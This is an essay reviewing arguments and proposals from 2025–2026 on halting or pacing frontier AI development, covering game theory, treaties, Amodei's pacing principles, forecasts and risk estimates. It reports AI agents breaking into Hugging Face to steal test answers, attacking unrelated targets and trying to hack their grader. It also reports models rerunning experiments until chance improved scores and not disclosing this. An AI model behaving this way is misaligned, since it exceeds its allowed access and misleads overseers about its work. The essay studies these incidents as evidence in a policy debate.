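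The answer changes if superintelligence might kill everyone. Suppose a government counts that outcome as −1,000. If it cheats and builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, when its rival would have kept the agreement, its regret is 1,001, so under the same rule it should now pause. The danger therefore does affect the choice, although *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* claims otherwise. A commenter on the piece makes a similar objection, that the cheat may lose too and so has no reason to hurry. The commenter adds that inspectors could check whether anyone was building advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The author replies that winning would then be a gamble with an uncertain prize, but that governments still could not tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or for a breakout. The author adds that the danger begins at a level of capability, which a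 developer might reach with less compute than the inspectors expected.

The author tentatively suggests that American and Chinese companies develop AI together, so that neither country wins the race. That would end the competition between the two countries, but AI would keep improving.

This argument holds only if enough people can try to build superintelligence without being caught, year after year, that somebody succeeds before a halt has served its purpose. It does not require any particular government to be hostile or ambitious. Better monitoring would weaken the argument, and cheaper training would strengthen it.

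### Incentives decide what people build

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and argue that people have little control over which technologies they develop. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy.

Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. The founders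 estimate that enough compute to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and his colleagues acknowledge that governments have held some technologies back, but argue that restraint is easy when something else does the job nearly as well. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but they argue that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They expect attempts to forgo AI to fail because its advantages would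 come quickly and in almost every kind of work.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies often leave useful inventions unused. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though they built long, straight roads. He also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, as governments did by subsidising renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He says today's AI industry owes its early start to choices that did not maximise profit: Google published the design that modern language models depend on, and donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

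These examples are good evidence against the claim that technologies must arrive in a fixed order and at a fixed time. They are weaker evidence about whether a halt could work. In most of them, people sped up a technology they wanted, whereas a halt would require rival governments to give up one they want. The unused wheel is a closer parallel, but it went unused without anyone having to enforce a ban on carts.

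Drago's more serious complaint is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. If people give up a technology, a determinist can say it never offered a decisive advantage, and if they adopt it, the determinist can say it did. The founders could answer this by saying beforehand which technologies offer such an advantage, and they have in effect done so for AI. A halt lasting a generation would count heavily against their theory. For now, though, their historical cases are a weak guide to AI. Anyone could copy encryption software almost for free once it was written, but training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips.

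Their point about substitutes could help the other side. If the existing models and specialised systems that MIRI's treaty allows delivered most of what people wanted from AI, giving up superintelligence would be more like giving up nuclear power than nuclear weapons. Barnett and his colleagues think AI able to replace workers entirely will be far more valuable than tools that help workers. Their argument depends on this, and on the advantages arriving soon enough that no country could risk waiting. A determinist would expect a halt to fail even if inspectors could see every data centre in the world, because governments would eventually choose to end it.

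Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, shares some of the founders' determinism and agrees that a society's technology largely shapes its character, but finds almost no argument in their essay that a fully automated world would be good. If such a world would be bad, even a temporary delay might be worth a great deal.

Barnett once took the prospect of a long halt more seriously. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the 2023 debate, he called such a pause "somewhat plausible" and warned that campaigners could make it more likely, though he noted that scientists had soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The two essays do not quite contradict each other, because an indefinite ban can still end, but politics has much more influence over events in the earlier one.

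Even the later essay leaves the timing open. Barnett and his colleagues accept that "delaying or regulating" a transformative technology may be possible, and they end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If engineers can make the technology arrive sooner, governments may also be able to delay it.

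## The case for slowing the race without stopping it

If people can change when a technology arrives, a slowdown might succeed where a halt would not. Many people who build frontier models now think so. Some doubt that governments would ever agree to a halt and others do not want one, but they believe developers could take longer over each step and spend the extra time on safety. A slowdown requires less of everyone than a halt, since companies can go on selling and improving their products, and a country that is ahead can start before its rivals agree to anything. But it also achieves less, so its supporters need to show that it would gain enough time to matter.

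### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

"Pacing the Frontier", which AI employees published on 28 July 2026, makes only one request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing automated AI development. It says the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need to slow development to gain time. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

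akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August, the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints a tally that compares the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn: about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

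The signatories did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want one. Because the request was narrow, people with different aims could sign it. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but they are little help in predicting when those insiders would use it.

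Soares thought the statement was too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look foolish for announcing that it could improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording understates the danger but thinks fewer people would have signed a stronger version.

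### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei still thought nobody could slow AI substantially. By September he was arguing that developers must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei feared this process could outrun people's ability to control it.

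His second reason was the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Amodei was struck that the agents, acting as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for one another's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small because their abilities were limited. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

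Amodei also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. When people called for a pause that year, he did not see how researchers would use it, because the models of the day could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

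His September plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

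*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common.

In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's strategy depends on that claim being true, because the company is itself racing to build superintelligence while trying to set a good example.

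Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he distrusts Anthropic, which he points out is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could benefit a company that is already ahead. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how fast the race should go, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

### Spending a lead

A developer or country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, calls this "burning a lead". It requires no agreement with anyone, but it can last only until rivals catch up.

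Amodei applies this reasoning to whole countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his claim that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Amodei argues, the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if those projects went well, China could use the resulting AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

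This limit is tight by Amodei's own figures. He says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they used the whole lead for safety work, they would gain a year at most, the lower end of the "extra year or two" he hopes for. To gain more, they would need China to slow down as well, or a longer lead than they appear to have.

The lead would last longer if Kokotajlo is right that American restraint would slow China too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that it might, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal.

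Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the American lead should be measured by research speed rather than by how far ahead American models are. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and he estimates that a leading American developer could do research nearly twice as fast as its Chinese counterpart if their models were equally good. American companies could therefore give up some of their head start, then match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety work or for customers. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays, and that OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. His argument depends on export controls continuing to limit China's supply of chips, and on American developers preventing China from stealing their models.

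Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei leaves the idea of a lead too vague. China might have more AI in its factories while America had AI that was better at mathematics. A slightly better model does not produce drones by itself, because people still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. If small gaps between models matter less to national power than Amodei thinks, democracies would have more room to slow down than he allows. Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese government.

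Amodei would keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. The two aims may conflict. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

### The rules Amodei proposes

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law, most of which Lifland quotes at length. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company meant to use it only in-house. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

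The fourth principle would limit how quickly AI systems can build their successors. After finishing a model much more capable than the last, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Under the fifth principle, pacing, regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

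The AI Futures Project supports most of this but doubts that the fifth principle is the best way to pace companies now. Whether a model is safe enough is a matter of judgement, and companies have an incentive to argue that theirs is. The group prefers to limit the compute that companies use for research, because auditors can measure it. In one version, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. It would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety research, so if it secretly used the compute set aside for safety to improve its models, its competitors would get the benefits too.

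Pachocki has suggested a different measure, in which developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, like the idea but worry that companies would game it. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text worse, and so seem weaker, but would be just as capable in practice.

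Even a well-run slowdown might leave an enormous risk. To illustrate how a regulator could set a limit, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition to AI better than the top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that means allowing each about a 1% risk per month, since the chance of at least one disaster in 18 months would be:

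1 − 0.99<sup>3 × 18</sup> ≈ 42%

The group chose these numbers as an example and is very unsure of them, but they help explain why it also wants an international deal. Someone who accepted them could support pacing because it is much better than nothing and still think it is far from enough.

### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It will try a 14-day version of the waiting period, and it has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic first wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American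 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The day after the announcement, Lifland published an estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as automating all of a company's programming. The model tracks effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were additional chips. To decide how much effective compute a milestone requires, the group starts from how much AI already speeds up engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how long the result takes to double. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, one doubling would make them twice as fast and the next three times as fast.

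The group can then compare when the milestones arrive with and without a given policy. The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic is postponing one training run, not its research. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the next model should start later but from a better position. A waiting period does more because it applies again each time a company finishes a better model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate its effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

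| Wait before using each new model for research | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 days in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants, because while a company waits to use its newest model, its researchers carry on with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of perhaps nine months instead.

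These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on the group's view that AI will soon speed up research enormously. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. But even if the true effect were five times the estimate, the delay would postpone dangerous AI by only about two weeks.

Amodei was measuring the sacrifice to the company. Six weeks is a lot when rivals are only months behind, even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay may also make the next model safer or harder to steal, which the estimate does not count. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Another suspects that Anthropic may simply have finished training one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway.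 A third replies that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the pause were fake. The embedded evaluators should also help establish whether it is real.

### Restraint that lasts only a few years

In March 2026, Carlsmith set out a position between Amodei's and that of people who want a halt. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a great deal. He is less confident about restraint in the actual world, but he argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, and he does not rule out more. So someone who expects governments to hold back for only a few years can still think the effort worthwhile.

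His main reason is that AI can do safety research too. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and AI systems could do far more work in the same time, so a short delay at the right moment might be very valuable. He also thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that the concentrated supply of chips would give governments a way to act on it.

Carlsmith also thinks people exaggerate how strongly countries are driven to race. He offers an example that is not a prisoner's dilemma. There is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and only 10% if neither rushes. Suppose your government values a world led by itself at 1, a world led by its rival at 0.5, a balance between them at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Your government can then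 expect:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If its rival rushes, a country does better by rushing too. But if the rival goes slowly, the country does better by going slowly as well, even if nobody would punish it for cheating. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each side mainly needs to be confident that the other will hold back, so a country that insists its rival is bound to race may help cause the race.

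The example works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that saw no risk of extinction would value winning alone at 1 and going slowly together at 0.75, so it would rush. Carlsmith acknowledges this and adds that such a government might not want an agreement. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate too much power in a few hands or help authoritarian countries gain ground. Progress could also build up during a pause and then reach an unprepared society all at once. A short period of restraint would leave less time for this buildup than one lasting decades.

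### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also slow one another down without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could eventually extend to bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing to build superintelligence, though all could keep developing AI that their rivals would tolerate. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

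This kind of deterrence does not depend on trust or goodwill, so it appeals to people who expect treaties to fail. Carlsmith lists mutually assured destruction among the existing dynamics that can be stabilising, and thinks such dynamics could help to restrain AI development internationally. But the threat of sabotage may be less stabilising than the threat of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival finishes, guessing at what is happening inside its laboratories. A government could start a war over an ordinary training run if it guessed wrong, or might act too late if it waited for better evidence. Each side would also have reason to hide its projects or move them underground, which would make those guesses less reliable.

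A large lead could make sabotage more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building AI that matched human intelligence, it might disrupt their work or move against Taiwan before the American advantage became permanent. A country that slowed down to use its lead to work on safety might therefore also become a less urgent target, if its rivals could see the slowdown.

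## How soon and how dangerous advanced AI is expected to be

Whether governments can stop or slow the AI race depends partly on how long they have. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate will come too late if AI systems take over AI research in 2027, but if that happens in 2045, governments will have time for several failed attempts. It also depends on how dangerous leaders think advanced AI would be, because few governments would give up something so valuable to avoid a risk they considered small.

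### When AI might take over AI research

Some of the best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff working there from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on compute, headcount and test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

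The estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, and when it included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

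Even so, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward considerably. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company would have one if it could do better with AI researchers and no humans than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

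The group tried several ways of predicting the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

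The dates are close together, but the methods draw on the same short period, and much of the data comes from one company. In the group's model, AI had a less than 4% chance of speeding up progress this much by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the group could not say with any confidence what had gone wrong with the model.

METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, doubling roughly every four or five months.

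### What AI researchers still cannot do

Completing a long task is different from having a good idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had not been exposed to the paper on this method, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave each 3,000 hours of AI chip time.

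Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this in its write-up. Newer models that had probably learned about the paper in training did better but still could not match the human method. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

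AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. A company can move twice as fast even if its AI invents nothing, as long as human researchers supply the ideas and AI writes the code and runs the experiments. The tests are strong evidence that nobody had fully automated AI research by the autumn of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the end of 2027, because at recent rates the models will have changed a great deal by then.

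Some people expect the remaining gaps to close slowly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive pace. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing its own threshold for automated AI research by late 2027. That is lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast, but the two are hard to compare because another company might reach that level first, and Google DeepMind might not immediately report reaching it.

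It may also be hard to tell when the threshold is near. In June, METR (2026) did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, but did not consider its measurement of the length of tasks Sol could complete to be robust. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) was warning that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure. A government that waited for proof before negotiating might get it too late.

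### How accurate forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a year and a half of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

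Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

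Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but forecasters underestimated AI's score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. The limited economic effect may matter to diplomacy as much as the test scores do, because voters and politicians are more likely to notice job losses than AI's progress in mathematics.

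The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred, but the group's later forecasts were too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months of new evidence. Forecasts this changeable could shift again, in either direction. Still, because so many people have underestimated AI, governments would be unwise to assume that they have until the 2030s.

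### How long agreements take

For 13 years, diplomats at the United Nations have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start working on rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they have until 2028 to produce something, and they did not commit to making it binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

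The forum where they met is especially slow because it decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 countries wanted a new law and that the forum has not produced one on any weapon in 30 years. The United States and China could make an agreement without asking anyone else, and their leaders needed only a summit to agree on a channel for AI incidents, so the talks are a poor guide to how long a deal between two countries would take. They are more useful as a warning about military powers, since activists blamed Russia and the United States, which are both developing such weapons, for blocking stronger language.

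A simple calculation shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose governments reach an agreement at a steady rate of 10% a year. The chance that they do so within T years is then:

1 − exp(−0.1T)

Two analysts could agree completely about how diplomacy works and still disagree about whether governments will act in time, because one expects superintelligence in two years and the other in fifteen. Suppose both put the chance of an agreement at about 18% within two years and 78% within fifteen. Someone who shared those estimates and thought the two dates equally likely would put the chance of an agreement in time at 48%.

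The rate need not stay the same. A disaster, a near miss or a frightening demonstration might persuade governments to negotiate seriously. Suppose that such a shock raises the rate from 10% to 50% a year:

| When the shock comes | Agreement within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18% | 39% | 78% |
| After 1 year | 45% | 88% | Over 99% |
| After 18 months | 33% | 85% | Over 99% |

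If the shock comes after eighteen months instead of a year, the chance of an agreement barely changes if governments have fifteen years, but falls by more than a quarter if they have only two. The shock may also never come. If there were an even chance of one after a year and otherwise none, the chance of an agreement within two years would be about 32%.

Governments have moved quickly after a scare in the past. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958 and made little progress for years. They signed a partial ban in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But they had already worked out what they disagreed about during the earlier talks, and the ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor.

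The formula overstates what could be done in the first few months. Even governments that want an agreement would need time to write it, and MIRI's draft treaty would then allow 120 days just to move chips into facilities open to inspectors. Preparing the text and the inspections beforehand would therefore be most valuable to people who expect a short deadline and a late shock.

### Why a short deadline cuts both ways

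If advanced AI arrives sooner, governments are less likely to finish negotiating in time. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz prefers international treaties to national laws or promises between companies, but warns that treaties might take years that people do not have. Shorter deadlines make weaker but faster measures more attractive. Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, who wants AI companies to form a consortium with limited protection from antitrust law so that they can coordinate delays, and who would deal with China later. Lifland and his colleagues think their forecast makes it urgent to pause or pace development without waiting for an international deal.

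But a short deadline also gives governments more reason to act. Few politicians would spend much to prevent something they expected in 2050. Carlsmith thinks political will could shift as evidence of the danger mounts and AI affects more people's lives directly. He adds that AI may provide new tools for coordination. If AI advances quickly, all this could happen within the same two years, and the rate in the formula would rise as the deadline approached.

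With long timelines, by contrast, diplomats would have plenty of time, but leaders might not see the point of an agreement until late. By then, better algorithms and cheaper chips might have made a halt harder to enforce. Someone who moves their forecast in either direction can therefore become more optimistic about stopping the race, depending on whether they think governments mainly lack time or motivation.

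The worst combination would be fast progress with no warning. If AI went from helping researchers to replacing them within a few months, while daily life stayed much the same, governments would have little time to act and would lack the fear that might help them act quickly. Even a shock that persuaded every government to act would come too late if it was the disaster they had wanted to prevent.

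### How dangerous people think it is

Estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, falls between Amodei's 10–25% and the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse at about 40%, and the chance of a future far worse than a wiser civilisation could have had at another 30%. He calls these figures very approximate. At the other extreme, Messer (2026) dismisses the fear entirely in *The death of humanity* and predicts "the most magical age in human history".

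Many of these observers have different levels of AI capability in mind, so a person's view that AI carries little risk may depend on how capable they expect it to be. Dean Ball, who signed the pacing letter, believes that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Mowshowitz thinks that if Ball were right about what AI will become, moderate prudence would leave people in a strong position, though he would still be slightly less optimistic than Ball. But he expects AI to surpass people at essentially everything and keep improving, and he thinks controlling it would take at least an extraordinary effort.

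A large danger justifies waiting only if waiting reduces it. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even a 99% risk would not justify a long delay unless the delay reduced it fast enough. About 60 million people die every year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence could prevent those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowered the chance of a fatal catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that people alive today would benefit from a delay of a few years at most.

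Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations, for whom the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. He puts that chance at about 0.1% a year. By his estimate, a delay is worth continuing as long as each year reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks researchers could easily manage this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

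This is one reason people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about how long a halt should last. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% and that alignment research could halve it within five years should support a five-year halt. If the risk is 1%, research can remove at most one percentage point, so if each year of delay does harm equivalent to 0.75 points, the harm would outweigh any possible benefit after about sixteen months.

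### How danger changes the race

A government's view of the danger also affects how it should expect a rival to behave, as Carlsmith's example of two countries shows. In that example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country wins the race, 60% if the rival wins and 10% if both go slowly. Extinction is again worth 0 and winning 1, but a future in which neither country dominates is now worth s, a value between 0 and 1, instead of 0.75.

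If the rival goes slowly and you race, you have a 50% chance of surviving to enjoy your victory, so racing is worth 0.5 on average. If you go slowly too, you have a 90% chance of reaching the shared future, which is worth 0.9s. Going slowly is better when s is greater than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. In general, it is better when:

s > (1 − risk if you race) ÷ (1 − risk if both go slowly)

| Risk if you race | Risk if both go slowly | How much a shared future must be worth |
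|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.96 |

In the last row, restraint still removes four-fifths of the risk, but a government would hold back only if it valued a shared future almost as highly as victory. In the third row, racing is very dangerous, but going slowly is nearly as dangerous, so there is less reason to hold back. A government might believe everything safety campaigners say about the danger and still race because it doubted that the extra time would help.

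The same figures determine whether the countries are in a stag hunt, where each would rather hold back if the other did, or a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing either way. With a shared future worth 0.75 and a world led by the rival worth 0.5, Carlsmith's risks produce a stag hunt. Now divide all three risks by ten, so that they are 5%, 6% and 1%. If the countries are equally likely to win when both race, your government can expect:

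| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| You race | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Each country now does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would rather go slowly together (0.74) than race together (0.71). Lower danger has turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would still benefit both countries, but each would be tempted to break it, so they would need inspections and penalties strong enough to prevent that. In the more dangerous version, it might be enough to reassure each country that the other will go slowly.

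Given Carlsmith's original risk figures, a government should go slowly only if it sees at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. If the shared future is worth 0.6 instead of 0.75, the threshold rises to 79%. Many governments would struggle to be that sure about a rival, which is why monitoring matters even in a stag hunt.

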